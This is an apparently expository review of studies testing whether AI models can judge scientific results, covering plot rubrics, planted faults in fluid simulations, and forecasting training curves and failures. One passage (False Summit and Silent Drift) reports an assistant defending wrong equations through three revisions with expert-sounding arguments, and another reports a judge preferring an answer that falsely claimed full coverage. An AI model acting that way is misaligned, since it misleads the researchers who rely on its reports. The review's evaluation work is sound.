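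The benchmark also can't measure false alarms, because the accepted model is wrong in all ten tasks. A reviewer that answered "explore" every time would not be penalized. This matters because language models sometimes find patterns that aren't there. In *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025), models asked to explain number series reported regularities in random ones. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini based explanations on tarot, football players and telephone codes, and these explanations didn't fit the numbers.

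### When the agent can choose its numbers

Wang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis*, ran a larger test with newer models, in which agents wrote code to answer 200 questions about business data. In one condition, the agent could see only the text its code printed, and in another, only the charts it drew. The text-only agent had a better chance than cmbagent's text reviewers of finding the statistic it needed, because it could keep computing new ones.

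Charts and text scored about the same, with charts slightly ahead. Charts did better on trends, patterns and anomalies, and text did better on looking up values and checking conditions. This agrees with the explanation of cmbagent's results, since spotting an odd shape in the residuals means recognizing a pattern. But the chart-only agent could have written numbers on its charts, so its score may not come entirely from reading shapes. In *CaTS-Bench* (2025), adding a plot did little to improve most models' descriptions of time series, but printing the values on the plot clearly helped with the maximum, minimum and mean.

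When Wang and colleagues let models use both text and charts, some rarely drew charts. Claude Sonnet 5 used charts alongside text on 98 of the 200 tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so on only two. The researchers then gave the models written advice on how to analyse data and when to draw charts. The advice raised accuracy on a separate test of analytical reports by an average of 2.8 points across four models. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the advice on analysis alone added 3.7 points and the advice on charts alone added 2.7, so only part of the benefit came from drawing more charts.

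Older and smaller models do worse with charts than with tables. In *Format Matters*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 12 open models to check claims from research papers against either a table or a chart of the same data. Eleven did better with tables. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of the strongest, scored 86.3 out of 100 with tables and 68.5 with charts, while people scored 94 with tables and 96 with charts. On a second set of claims, Qwen's gap was only two points (92.1 with tables and 90.1 with charts). The first set came from papers that presented the results in tables, which may have favoured tables. Annotators wrote the second set while looking at the chart.

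A reviewer can use both the plot and the numbers. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 redraw a chart from an image and then answer questions about the chart. The model did best, at 81%, when it could both zoom in on its copy and look up the copy's exact values. The copy could contain mistakes, so a reviewer with access to the real data might do better. *VESTA* (2026) describes a system that gives its reviewing model a numerical score for how well each statistical model predicts the data, and a plot of those predictions over the data. The reviewing model has to describe how the predictions visibly differ from the data before it suggests changes.

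### When the rubric is wrong

The image and text reviewers both need some idea of what a correct result looks like. Cosmologists know the microwave background's spectrum in great detail, so GPT-4o could write a good rubric for it. Gandhi and colleagues did not test the image reviewer without a rubric, so their results don't show how much the rubric contributed.

Models often write poor rubrics for other kinds of work. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers to a request, using 1,147 deliberately difficult pairs. GPT-5.1 chose correctly 54.6% of the time with a rubric it wrote and 82.9% with one that experts wrote. Rubrics from five automatic methods included only 26 to 54% of the experts' criteria. The pairs came from chat, coding and similar tasks, so the gap may differ for scientific plots.

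*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that a bad rubric can be worse than none. In *RubricBench*, all seven judges did 1.6 to 19 points better on average with their own rubrics than without any, but a rubric can still hurt in individual cases. One request asked for code that would convert every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The model wrote its rubric as if it were, and the judge then preferred an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything over one that stated its limits. GPT-4o also writes cmbagent's rubrics from the task description, so a mistaken assumption in the description can end up in the rubric.

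Even when the rubric states the theory correctly, the judge can mistake a real anomaly for an error. In correction mode, GPT-4o has to explain why each departure from the expected features is invalid, though the instructions tell it to leave out features it isn't sure about. One example in the instructions is the dip in a star's brightness when a planet passes in front of it. In that example, the dip should be symmetric and flat-bottomed, and any other shape points to a wrong size for the planet or star, or to a data-processing error. But some real planets trail dust and produce asymmetric dips. The judge could repeatedly reject an accurate plot of such a planet, and the coding agents might eventually remove the signal as if it were an error.

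Discovery mode would treat the same dip as something to investigate. In task 10 of the benchmark, the finding is the altered Hubble constant, but correction mode would count the resulting changes in the spectrum as faults. The user has to choose the mode before seeing the plot, when nobody yet knows whether a surprise in it will be a mistake or a discovery.

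## Can a model tell a broken result from a sound one?

Two experiments from 2026 planted faults in fluid simulations and asked a model to judge each case. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 flagged 14 of 16 faulty cases. In the other, a small Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, accepted 12 of 13 faults on every attempt, although all 13 were present in the evidence it received. The two results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because GPT-5.5 also flagged every sound case it received.

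### How a simulation can finish and still be wrong

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) divides a space into small cells and calculates, step by step, how the pressure and velocity of a liquid or gas change in each one. Both experiments used OpenFOAM, a free CFD program. A run finishes when it reaches the end point given in a settings file. Finishing shows that the arithmetic didn't break down, but the inlet speed, channel shape or equations could still differ from what the experimenter wanted, and the end point could be too early.

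A small change in one setting can turn a harmless mistake into a serious one. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, give the example of a simulation of moving atoms that should advance in steps of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). With steps of 1 femtosecond, the simulation wastes computing time but gives a valid answer, which they call a benign error. With steps of 10, it crashes and everybody notices, which they call a loud error. With steps of 3, it runs to the end but gives corrupted thermodynamics, which they call a silent error. Many silent errors do appear in a plot or a number once somebody thinks to look, so the paper's claim that they leave no signal in the output and can be caught only by reading the script is too strong as a general rule.

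With strong agents, silent errors may now be the most common kind. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 build simulations of factories. Of 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid simulation and six ran out of tokens before producing one. The other 30 produced simulations that built and ran but gave wrong answers, so checking only that a simulation builds and runs caught none of them. In two of the 30, the agent read minutes as hours. It still found the best sizes for the storage areas between machines, but its production rate was 60 times too low. When the researchers planted 45 defects in correct simulations, the same check rejected only four, all of them missing connections that jammed the line.

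Engineers have standard checks that go beyond how a run ended. NASA's *Convergence Monitoring*, a guide to one of its flow solvers, recommends tracking an overall quantity such as drag. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Solution Consistency* recommends checking balances, since whatever flows into a closed duct should also flow out. Both checks are useful, but each would have led to the wrong conclusion about one of the flows described below.

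### GPT-5.5 and the planted failures

*AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that plans fluid simulations, runs them and writes a paper about them. After each run, an agent chooses what to plot and writes the plotting code. GPT-5.5 then checks the figures twice, first only for readability and then for whether they show the expected flow features and meet the experiment's written requirement. After the second check, it answers "proceed", "revise" or "rerun".

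In ordinary use, this review caught an error that could not have appeared in the solver's log. When a flow passes over a backward-facing step, a sudden drop in the floor, it separates from the floor and meets it again downstream. The system's script placed that meeting point at −0.03 to −0.04 step heights, which would be upstream of the drop, and gave exactly the same value for three different turbulence models. GPT-5.5 flagged the values, and the system didn't rank the models. A one-line test that the distance is positive would also have caught the error.

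For the planted-fault test, the researchers took four runs that had passed this review in production: a jet, a backward-facing step, a flow over hills and a flow through a channel. They copied each run five times, made one change to each of four copies and left the fifth unchanged.

| Kind of case | What the researchers changed | Flagged by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing output | Deleted a folder of measurements or the last two saved states | 4 of 4 |
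| Wrong magnitude | Rewrote the requirement to demand a value the run could not reach | 4 of 4 |
| Broken post-processing | Replaced measurements or flow fields with zeros | 4 of 4 |
| Unfinished run | Kept only the first tenth of the run or less | 2 of 4 |
| Unaltered copy | Nothing | 4 of 4 |

The "wrong magnitude" cases are easier than the name suggests. They changed only the requirement and left the simulation as it was, so GPT-5.5 didn't need to know the right magnitude. It only had to notice that a figure disagreed with the text next to it.

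GPT-5.5 missed two of the four unfinished runs, the jet and the channel. The jet run stopped at time 0.5 instead of 8, and the researchers had edited the settings file so that 0.5 was also the planned end. The figures therefore looked complete, and GPT-5.5 wasn't asked whether the run was long enough for the flow to settle. The paper mentions this edit only for the two missed runs. GPT-5.5 may have caught the other two by noticing that the planned and actual end times didn't match, which requires no judgement about the flow.

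### Four false alarms out of four

The paper's main text reports the 14 detections and mentions the four unaltered copies, but gives the verdicts on those copies only in an appendix. GPT-5.5 had a detection rate of 87.5%, but it also answered "revise" for all four unaltered copies, a false alarm rate of 100%.

The reviewer passed only two of the 20 cases, and both were faulty. Passing two cases at random would produce the same result 63% of the time (16/20 × 15/19), so this is what one would expect from a reviewer that cannot tell faulty cases from sound ones. The cases it flagged were also no more likely to be faulty (78%) than the full set (80%).

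Somasekharan and colleagues attribute the false alarms to their test setup. The test produced fewer figures than the full system does, and the requirement for the unaltered copies mentioned outputs, such as a spectrum of the measurements, that none of those figures showed. GPT-5.5 correctly noted that these outputs were missing. The explanation is plausible because the same four runs had passed in production with a fuller set of figures.

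But this explanation also casts doubt on the 14 detections. The test counted flags regardless of the reason, so missing figures could have caused some of the correct flags too. With every figure present, GPT-5.5 might raise fewer false alarms and also detect fewer faults, but the test can't show how much either rate would change.

The production record doesn't settle this. The appendix reports that GPT-5.5 caught "7/21 silent failures" across four production studies, then describes the resulting 33% as a rate over runs that had already passed the solver-level review. If the 21 are all the runs that passed, some of them were presumably sound, and 33% is not a detection rate. (The appendix also counts 19 model calls for the 20 planted-fault cases, without explaining the difference.)

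### Letting code decide

Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani (2026), in *CFD Forge*, published in October, took the verdict away from the model. For each type of flow, they wrote a "contract", which is a list of deterministic checks with numerical limits. The contract for gas flowing through a nozzle has 20 checks. Over the last 2 milliseconds of the run, for example, the flow in and the flow out must agree to within 0.1%, and the flow fields must change by less than 0.2%. The pressure at the exit must be within 5% of the theoretical value. Code applies the checks and returns one of four decisions:

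- **Accept:** every check passes, and the contract covers everything that the request depends on.
- **Correct and rerun:** the solution is healthy but incomplete, and the system has an approved way to continue or improve it.
- **Reject:** the solution breaks a limit for some other reason, or it is still unfinished when no permitted correction remains.
- **Inconclusive:** the evidence or the contract can't settle the question.

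Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite turns a plain-language request into settings, reads the measurements, names a likely cause for any problem and chooses the next action from a fixed list. The list includes accepting the result, running for longer, using a finer mesh and stopping. Code can refuse the model's choice. The records of 19 sessions contain 28 proposals from the model and three refusals.

The clearest refusal came in a simulation of supersonic flow over a step. The user had asked whether the result depended on the size of the mesh cells. Gemini proposed a finer mesh, the system went from 4,032 cells to 16,128, and both solutions passed their checks. Gemini then proposed accepting the result, but the code blocked this because nobody had set a limit on how much the answer may change between meshes. The run ended as inconclusive. The refusal was right because passing those checks doesn't show that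 the answer has stopped changing with the mesh.

### Four ways to reach a verdict

Oza and colleagues replayed 36 recorded states through four controllers to find out what the checks contribute. Sixteen states came from real runs. Eighteen were planted faults, each changing one entry in the record of an accepted run. For example, one marked the solver as not completed, and another made the minimum of a flow field negative. The last two states reproduced errors in the checks themselves.

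The first controller is a fixed rule that turns failed checks into a decision without calling a model. The second is CFD Forge as designed, where Gemini receives the measurements and check results and proposes an action, and code gives the verdict. The third uses the same Gemini proposal as the verdict, with no code to overrule it. In the fourth, Gemini receives the measurements without the list of failed checks and gives the verdict alone.

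| Controller | States from real runs (16) | Planted faults (18) | States with a faulty check (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 16 of 16 correct | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 |
| CFD Forge | 79 of 79 | 53 of 53 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini with check results, no veto | 74 of 79 | 53 of 53 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini alone | 72 of 79 | 3 of 53 | 5 of 10 |

The fixed rule gave one answer per state. The researchers queried Gemini three times on each planted fault and five times on every other state, and excluded failed calls. For a planted fault, any decision other than acceptance counts as correct.

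Working alone, Gemini accepted 17 of the 18 planted faults on every completed attempt. This overstates its weakness, because five of the faults, such as a missing boundary, changed entries that it never received. It accepted 12 of the 13 detectable faults every time, and only an explicit report of a fatal error led it to reject a run. The 12 included the run marked "solver_completed: false". Gemini's usual reason for accepting that run was that it had reached its target time.

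Gemini did much better on the 16 states from real runs, where all seven of its errors were false acceptances. Five came from a supersonic flow over a tall step, in which the checks did not detect the expected pressure jump anywhere. The other two came from a flawed nozzle run, which Gemini accepted on two of five attempts although the evidence was the same each time.

In 93 decisions made with the check results available, Gemini never accepted anything it should have rejected. The task required little judgement, though, because the record lists the checks that failed, and the fixed rule did equally well without a model. The rule's perfect score is partly built in, since the contract's decision is by definition the right answer for a state from a real run, and the checks turned out to measure every planted fault.

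The comparison also didn't test whether the veto blocks bad acceptances, because Gemini never proposed to accept a state with a failed check once it could see the results. The veto did change the label on 66 of 142 decisions, mostly from "inconclusive" to "reject". In the version without a veto, all five errors were also "inconclusive" where the contract required "reject", because Gemini stopped the run with the tall step and stopping counts as inconclusive.

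### The corrections Gemini proposed

The fixed rule stopped at all 18 planted faults. For eight of them, Gemini suggested a repair on at least one attempt. When the recorded Courant number (the number of cells the flow crosses in one time step) wasn't finite, it proposed lowering the limit on that number. When the number of cells was wrong, it proposed rebuilding the case from the approved specification. Nobody ran these repairs, though they sound sensible. For five faults, the proposal changed from one attempt to the next. Code rejected two of the proposals, both for a finer mesh, because the failed checks were unrelated to resolution.

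In the live sessions, the system carried out some of Gemini's proposals. It extended a nozzle run from 1 to 6 milliseconds and a supersonic run from time 2 to time 4, and both then passed. Oza and colleagues point out that a simple rule tied to the failed check would have led to the same choices. They see the model's value in work that such a rule can't do, like turning a written request into a simulation, but their comparison didn't measure that.

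### Unfinished runs that look complete

The nozzle run shows that agreement with theory can mislead. After 1 millisecond, conditions at the exit were within 0.7% of the theoretical values, and a reviewer who knew those values might have approved the run. But the flow in and the flow out still differed by 1.35%, more than 13 times the limit, and two other checks found that the flow was still changing. After 6 milliseconds, everything had settled. In the main run of the same nozzle, the settled exit pressure was 1.83% from theory, a worse match than the unsettled flow had given. CFD Forge removes the theoretical values from the evidence before Gemini receives it, which prevents this particular mistake.

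A cube in a turbulent channel flow is a harder case. Oza and colleagues simulated it outside the agent system and assessed the result afterwards. The solver finished without trouble, and inflow matched outflow almost exactly. Over the last quarter of the run, the drag drifted by only 0.075% of its mean, against a limit of 2%. Anyone following the usual advice to watch the drag would have concluded that the flow had settled.

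The sideways force on the cube had not settled. It swings from one side to the other, so its average stays near zero even while the swings grow. The check therefore takes the average size of the force, ignoring its direction, and compares the two halves of the final stretch:

growth = (average size in second half) / (average size in first half) = 0.00385 / 0.00183 = 2.10

The limit is 1.25, so the code rejected the run. The force was still only about half a percent of the drag, which helps to explain why images of the sideways velocity at four times, from a quarter of the way through the run to the end, looked almost identical. A VLM that saw only those images would have had no visible sign of the problem.

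The researchers added this check after they had the data, so it is weaker evidence than a check with a limit set in advance. But any limit below 2.10 would have given the same verdict.

The researchers then gave Gemini the cube's numerical record three times, without the limit or the verdict. The input was identical each time, and they had set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. The first and third times, Gemini diagnosed a flow that was still developing and proposed to continue the run. The second time, it read the same growth as a numerical failure and proposed to stop. The record mentioned six solver warnings without describing them, though they were only routine notices about the precision of time values. Gemini recognised the growth all three times and never accepted the run, but the researchers had helped it by stating in the prompt that a completed run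 doesn't prove a developed flow and by asking it to consider every component of the force.

### When the check is wrong

When code decides every verdict, a mistake in the code can produce a wrong one. In the first session on the supersonic step, a check searched the solver's log for signs of a fatal error and matched a harmless line that OpenFOAM prints at start-up. The run was healthy, but Gemini was instructed to treat the checks as authoritative, so it proposed to stop, and the code approved. After the researchers corrected the search, the same run passed without a new simulation.

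The second faulty check was on mass balance. When a run stopped and resumed, the check compared records from before and after the break as if they were consecutive, so mass seemed to be missing. The run only needed more time, but the fixed rule and both versions of Gemini that received the check results stopped it. Gemini on its own, which never received the faulty result, correctly asked for more time on all five attempts, and these are the five correct answers in the last column of the table. All four controllers treated the false fatal error as real.

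Both mistakes were false alarms, which wasted time but let no bad result through. The replay included no check with the opposite mistake, which would accept bad results.

Even a correctly programmed check can be the wrong one for the flow. In the accepted run over a step at twice the speed of sound, 16% less gas was leaving the channel than entering it at the final moment. A simple test that inflow equals outflow would have rejected the run, but the missing gas was accumulating inside the channel, behind a shock that was moving upstream. The contract for this flow tests a fuller balance:

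(change in stored mass per unit time) + (outflow − inflow) = 0

The run satisfied this to within about 6 parts in 100 billion. Someone had to know beforehand that this flow would still be changing at the end.

### Why the two results differ

GPT-5.5 flagged 18 of 20 cases, while Gemini on its own accepted nearly every planted fault. Part of the difference is that GPT-5.5 tends to object and Gemini tends to approve, but the counts are too small to say how strong either tendency is.

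The prompts probably account for some of this. GPT-5.5 had to compare a few figures with a written requirement, and it could object to anything the requirement mentioned that the figures lacked. Gemini had to give an overall verdict on a long record in which almost every entry was healthy. Within the CFD Forge comparison, Gemini's instructions and possible answers also differed depending on whether it saw the check results, so we can't be certain that the check results caused the drop from 12 false acceptances to none.

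The faults also differed. Deleted or zeroed data can leave a plot empty or flat, with little else in the figure to reassure the reviewer. In CFD Forge, the planted fault was one bad entry among many good ones. The entry "Solver not completed" was explicit, but the same record showed that the run had reached its target time. A real crash would usually change both entries. Given this conflict, Gemini went with the majority of the entries. It did better on real runs, where the model and prompt were the same and only the states differed, which fits this explanation. However, some of those states were sound, so a reviewer inclined to accept would get them right anyway.

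It is unclear whether images or numbers made the difference. Images helped in cmbagent's small benchmark, where the alternative was a short summary of statistics. A wrong shape or a missing vortex would be easier to see in a picture than in a list of averages. But a picture of the flow can't show that a solver stopped early, and in the cube case it didn't show the growing force that was visible in the numbers.

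The difference between the models may also explain part of the gap. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is built for speed, with a typical response time of 1.3 seconds in this test, and Oza and colleagues expect that a stronger model might do better alone. GPT-5.5 is a larger model, although newer ones have overtaken it. Nobody has given both models the same cases, so we can't tell from these two studies how much of the gap comes from the model. Measuring this would require giving both models the same faulty cases in both formats, with the same prompt, and about as many sound cases.

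### Faults in the physics

In both experiments, the researchers planted the faults after a good simulation had finished, by deleting files, shortening runs, rewriting a requirement or editing a record. They never changed an equation or a material property and reran the solver. One fault in CFD Forge marked the numerical recipe as edited, but nobody simulated the edited version. So neither experiment tests silent errors that produce a complete, consistent and plausible set of wrong results.

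*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes several such errors, none of them planted. Between April and May 2026, a researcher with no training in fluid mechanics built a simulation of graphene growing on copper in a hot tube, with help from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Methane, which supplies the carbon, flows in and warms from 300 to 1,273 kelvin, so the density of the gas, ρ, falls to about a quarter of its inlet value.

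Both assistants left the density out of the methane transport equation. If ρ is the gas density, u is the velocity and Y is the share of methane in the gas, the flow should conserve ρuY, but their equation conserved uY. The gas speeds up about fourfold as it expands, so Y has to fall towards a quarter of its inlet value to keep uY constant. In the simulation, it dropped to about 27% of that value with no chemical reaction. The plot looked like methane being used up by growing graphene, which is what the researcher expected to see. Switching the reaction off exposes the error, because the methane share should then be the same everywhere.

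A second group of errors made the simulated graphene cover the copper about 200 times too fast. One was leaving out the factor that slows growth as the free surface runs out. When the researcher questioned the results, the assistant defended them through three revisions of the simulation, although the equations were still wrong. Its arguments sounded expert and relied on the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed of the flow. An inlet speed of 14.6 metres per second, instead of the correct 3.45, also went uncorrected through 13 further prompts.

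This is one researcher's experience with one problem, and the assistants were defending their own work, so it gives no detection rate for a separate reviewer. It does show that a better planted-fault test should include errors that produce plausible plots. A VLM could easily have approved the methane plot, because the plot contains the feature that a correct one would have. CFD Forge avoids such errors by copying its equations from a tested recipe, but this works only for types of flow that somebody has already set up.

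Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira came closer to the right kind of test by planting defects in the factory simulations themselves and rerunning them. Even with a correct version to compare against, they caught only 32 of the 45 defects. The other 13 didn't change the compared quantities enough to be detected.

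## What can a model infer from a training curve?

Training a network produces a record from the first steps, so a reviewer can look at a run before it ends. Researchers routinely watch the early part of the loss curve and stop runs that look unpromising. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether language models can do the same. The models received the curves as lists of numbers, so the results don't show how well a vision-language model would do with a picture of a curve.

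### Predicting the other 80%

The Tea Leaves benchmark uses 682 real language-model training runs. These include 150 runs each of pretraining (training a model on large amounts of text), fine-tuning (training an existing model on examples of good answers) and reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers). The other 232 are fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning runs that 184 users posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

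For each run, the forecasting model sees the first 20% of the curve, the settings, a description and excerpts of the training code. It then predicts the loss or reward at eight later points, from 30% to 100% of the planned run. The skill score compares its error with that of a trivial forecast that repeats the last visible value:

S = 1 − (mean absolute error of the forecast) / (mean absolute error of repeating the last value)

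A perfect forecast scores 1, and a negative score means repeating the last value would have been better. In one pretraining run, the loss fell from 11.21 to 6.79 in the visible part of the curve and ended at 5.14. Claude Opus 5 predicted an end value of 4.98. Its average error over the eight points was 0.045, against 1.24 for repeating 6.79, so its score was 1 − 0.045/1.24 = 0.96. When it saw only the curve, its average error was 0.58, for a score of 0.53. To combine runs, the researchers take a geometric mean of the error ratios, so that halving the error on one run and doubling it on another cancel out.

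| Forecaster | Pretraining and fine-tuning losses | Reinforcement learning, mostly rewards | Runs from Hugging Face users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| LC-PFN (curve fitter) | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

LC-PFN is a small network trained on artificial learning curves. It extends a curve using no information about the experiment. On smooth losses it nearly ties with the best language models, and the gap between 0.66 and 0.62 is within the margin of error. The language models outperform LC-PFN mainly on curves that it predicts badly, and they do worse on the quarter that it predicts best.

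Reward curves are much noisier than loss curves, and many hardly move after the visible part, so the last value is already a good guess. Only some of the language models have a clear lead here. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 on loss curves but −0.15 on reward curves, because it kept predicting improvements that didn't come. In about half of its forecasts, the predicted path went outside the run's full range of values.

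Every method lost most of its skill on the runs from Hugging Face users, which log their metrics sparsely. In these runs, each of the ten averages that the model sees summarizes a median of seven measurements, compared with 59 in the pretraining and fine-tuning sets. Zhao and colleagues thinned the denser curves to match and added similar noise. Even the best smooth curve, fitted with hindsight, then matched the data almost as poorly as it did on the Hugging Face runs. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the logs, and a better model could not recover the missing measurements.

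All of these runs were public, so the language models might have seen some of them in training. To check this, the researchers tested the models on 129 runs that began after 26 September 2026, too late to be in any model's training data. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 0.74 and LC-PFN scored 0.64, so memory doesn't explain the language models' results. However, most of the new runs had smooth pretraining losses, and a conventional statistical model trained on past runs scored slightly higher, at 0.76.

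### When the description overrides the curve

The settings and description help most when the start of a curve is misleading. Many runs begin with a warmup, in which the learning rate (the size of each training step) rises from near zero, so the loss may fall slowly at first even in a healthy run. On pretraining runs where warmup took up at least half of the visible part of the curve, adding the settings, description and code cut Claude Opus 5's error by 36%.

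The same information can also make predictions worse. On 47 fine-tuning runs that passed over their data several times, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.57 with the curve alone and 0.01 with the full context. Once it knew the number of passes, it predicted a fall in loss 2.7 times as large as the actual fall, and 43 of its 47 explanations mentioned memorisation or overfitting. In one of these runs, the loss was 0.625 at the cutoff and ended at 0.526. Claude predicted 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with the context. Repeated data often leads to memorisation, so the reasoning was sensible, but Claude relied on it too heavily when the curve suggested a much smaller fall.

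GPT-5.6 Sol adjusted its forecasts in the same direction but by less, and they improved. Neither model could see the rest of the curve, so their forecasts could be wrong without contradicting the evidence. But a reviewer with strong expectations about a type of run could make a similar mistake when judging whether a curve looks normal.

In another test, the researchers replaced each run's context with that of a different run from the same source. GPT-5.6 Sol's errors hardly changed, so it was apparently using the context to recognise the kind of run and got little from details specific to that run.

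### Changes that the early curve doesn't show

A description of one specific change can matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 copies of a small language model for 500 steps and showed the first 100. In some copies, the code froze the embeddings, the part of the network that represents individual words, from step 150 onwards. In others, it froze them from step 50, and in some of these it released them at step 150. Freezing the embeddings raised the final loss, and releasing them lowered it.

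The models then predicted which of two runs would finish with the lower loss. In 36 pairs, the two runs followed almost the same curve up to the cutoff and differed only afterwards. With a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly in all 36 and Claude Opus 5 in 35. With the curves alone, they were right 51% and 54% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

In another 18 pairs, the run that was behind at step 100 always finished ahead. Both models picked the wrong run every time from the curves alone, and the right one every time once they had the descriptions. So the models can predict something about how a code change affects training. However, this experiment covers only one kind of change, and its effects were large.

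An accurate forecast could save computing time by identifying the best run early. On ten real sets of pretraining runs, the researchers simulated stopping every run 20% of the way through training except the one that GPT-5.6 Sol expected to finish best. The chosen run ended very close to the best result. Continuing the runs that were already ahead required keeping more of them to get equally close, so the forecasts saved 33.5% of the training budget on one group of sets and 42.6% on the other. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts gave no advantage over keeping the current leaders.

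### Why a good forecast isn't a verdict

Predicting where a training curve will go is different from judging whether the result is sound. If test data has leaked into the training set, as it did in The AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper, a perfect forecaster will correctly predict a low test loss, even though the result is invalid.

The same limit applies to *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model to predict a machine-learning program's output, including error messages, training logs and the validation score, without running the program. On 1,700 new programs, a language model judged that the predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time. The best general-purpose model tested, a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 41.1%.

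Correctly predicting the error message of a program that crashes is close to diagnosing the problem, but for a program that runs to the end, the prediction is mainly a score. A leak would inflate both the predicted score and the real one. Scores were also easier to guess because the new programs addressed the same 17 tasks as the training programs. Copying a typical result for the task came within 5% of the true score 55% of the time, compared with 78% for the trained model and 19% for DeepSeek.

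### Matching a curve to its settings

Diagnosis means inferring what produced a curve. One part of Tea Leaves comes closer to testing this. The model sees two completed curves and two lists of settings from the same set of experiments, and has to match each curve to its settings. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Over 340 pairs, five of the nine models were right more than 80% of the time: Claude Opus 5 (86%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (85%), GPT-5.6 Sol (85%), Kimi K3 (83%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (82%). GPT-5.6 Luna was right 69% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next-80B were at chance. Haiku had scored 0.61 on forecasting losses, close to the best models, so a model can extend a curve quite well even if it is poor at inferring which settings shaped it.

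The models were most accurate at recognising differences in model size, starting checkpoint or the length of a reinforcement-learning run, getting 96 to 100% correct. They were less accurate on the learning rate, which is one of the first things a researcher would suspect when training goes badly. Some pairs differed only in how the code implemented the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) or the learning-rate schedule. Every model scored at chance on these pairs when given only the settings. When the researchers also supplied the differences between the two scripts, GPT-5.6 Sol got 88% right.

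The order of presentation also affected the model's answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81% on pretraining pairs when the researchers combined its answers over both orders, but it was right in both orders on only 65% of them.

These scores probably overstate how well the models would do as reviewers. A reviewer usually has one curve and isn't given two explanations, one of which must be right. When Zhao and colleagues offered four options instead of two, no model scored above 34%, and guessing would give 25%. They suggest that the models compare two candidates with each other and don't really evaluate either one alone. Naming a fault from training metrics is even harder, because the true cause may not be among the candidates.

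### Warning of a failure in advance

For the failure test, the researchers drew 100 runs whose own metrics showed a failure. In each, the loss had jumped and never recovered, the reward had collapsed, a value had stopped being a finite number, or the KL divergence had exploded. In reinforcement learning, KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from a reference version, usually the one it started as. The researchers matched each failing run with two healthy ones from the same source, for 200 healthy runs in total.

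In one version of the test, a monitor saw a stretch of the log covering 10% of the planned run and estimated how likely the run was to fail. For failing runs, the stretch ended before the failure. When that gap was 2% of the run, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each rated a failing run more likely to fail than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the gap was 10%, this fell to 61% for Claude and 67% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

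The other version is closer to real use. The monitor checked each run at up to four points, each time using the full log up to that point. The researchers set its threshold to allow about one false alarm for every five healthy runs.

| Monitor | Failing runs flagged in advance | Median warning, as a share of the planned run |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees trained on curve statistics | 41% | 60% |
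| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 9% |
| Logistic regression | 35% | 10% |
| Rule based on the size of the gradient | 30% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 6% |
| Rule based on spikes in the loss | 17% | 8% |

Every monitor in the table caught fewer than half of the failures. A simple threshold on the KL divergence caught 51%, but the researchers excluded it because they had used the same quantity to label 38 of the 100 runs as failures. GPT-5.6 Luna did barely better than flagging one run in five at random, which would catch roughly 20%. In the ranking test, adding a language model's estimate to the numerical statistics made almost no difference.

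The false alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, where most runs are healthy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs will fail. At these rates, GPT-5.6 Sol would flag 18 of the 50, along with about 190 healthy runs, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct. Stopping every flagged run would waste far more work than it saved.

The models' stated reasons offer a clue to which alarms deserve attention. Among 90 alarms examined, the models cited the run's settings for 77% of the false ones and 50% of the correct early ones. For correct alarms, they more often cited the shape of the curve or the size of the gradient. Recent data was also more useful than old data. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did best when given the last stretch of the run before the warning point, and were close to guessing when given only the first 10%.

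The test measures prediction, so it doesn't give a detection rate for a reviewer who sees the finished log. Detection should be easier, since the finished curve shows the jump or collapse. But the test only included failures that eventually showed up in a metric. A run with leaked data or the wrong objective may never show such a sign, in which case the test would have counted it as healthy.

### Related runs help more than tools

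Researchers judge a curve partly by comparing it with others they have seen. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three runs with the most similar settings. They chose these from a collection of 1,726 runs, leaving out any from the same set of experiments. The model's error on loss curves fell by 39% on average, compared with 3% when it received three random runs. However, the similar runs more than doubled the error on 11 to 16% of the questions. A curve-fitting network given the same three runs and the main settings did about as well as the model, so most of the benefit seems to come from the extra curves.

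Training on past runs can give a model experience with training curves. After training on 918 runs, a model with 2 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, roughly matched Claude Opus 5 at predicting loss curves. On reinforcement learning curves, its predictions were worse than repeating the last value.

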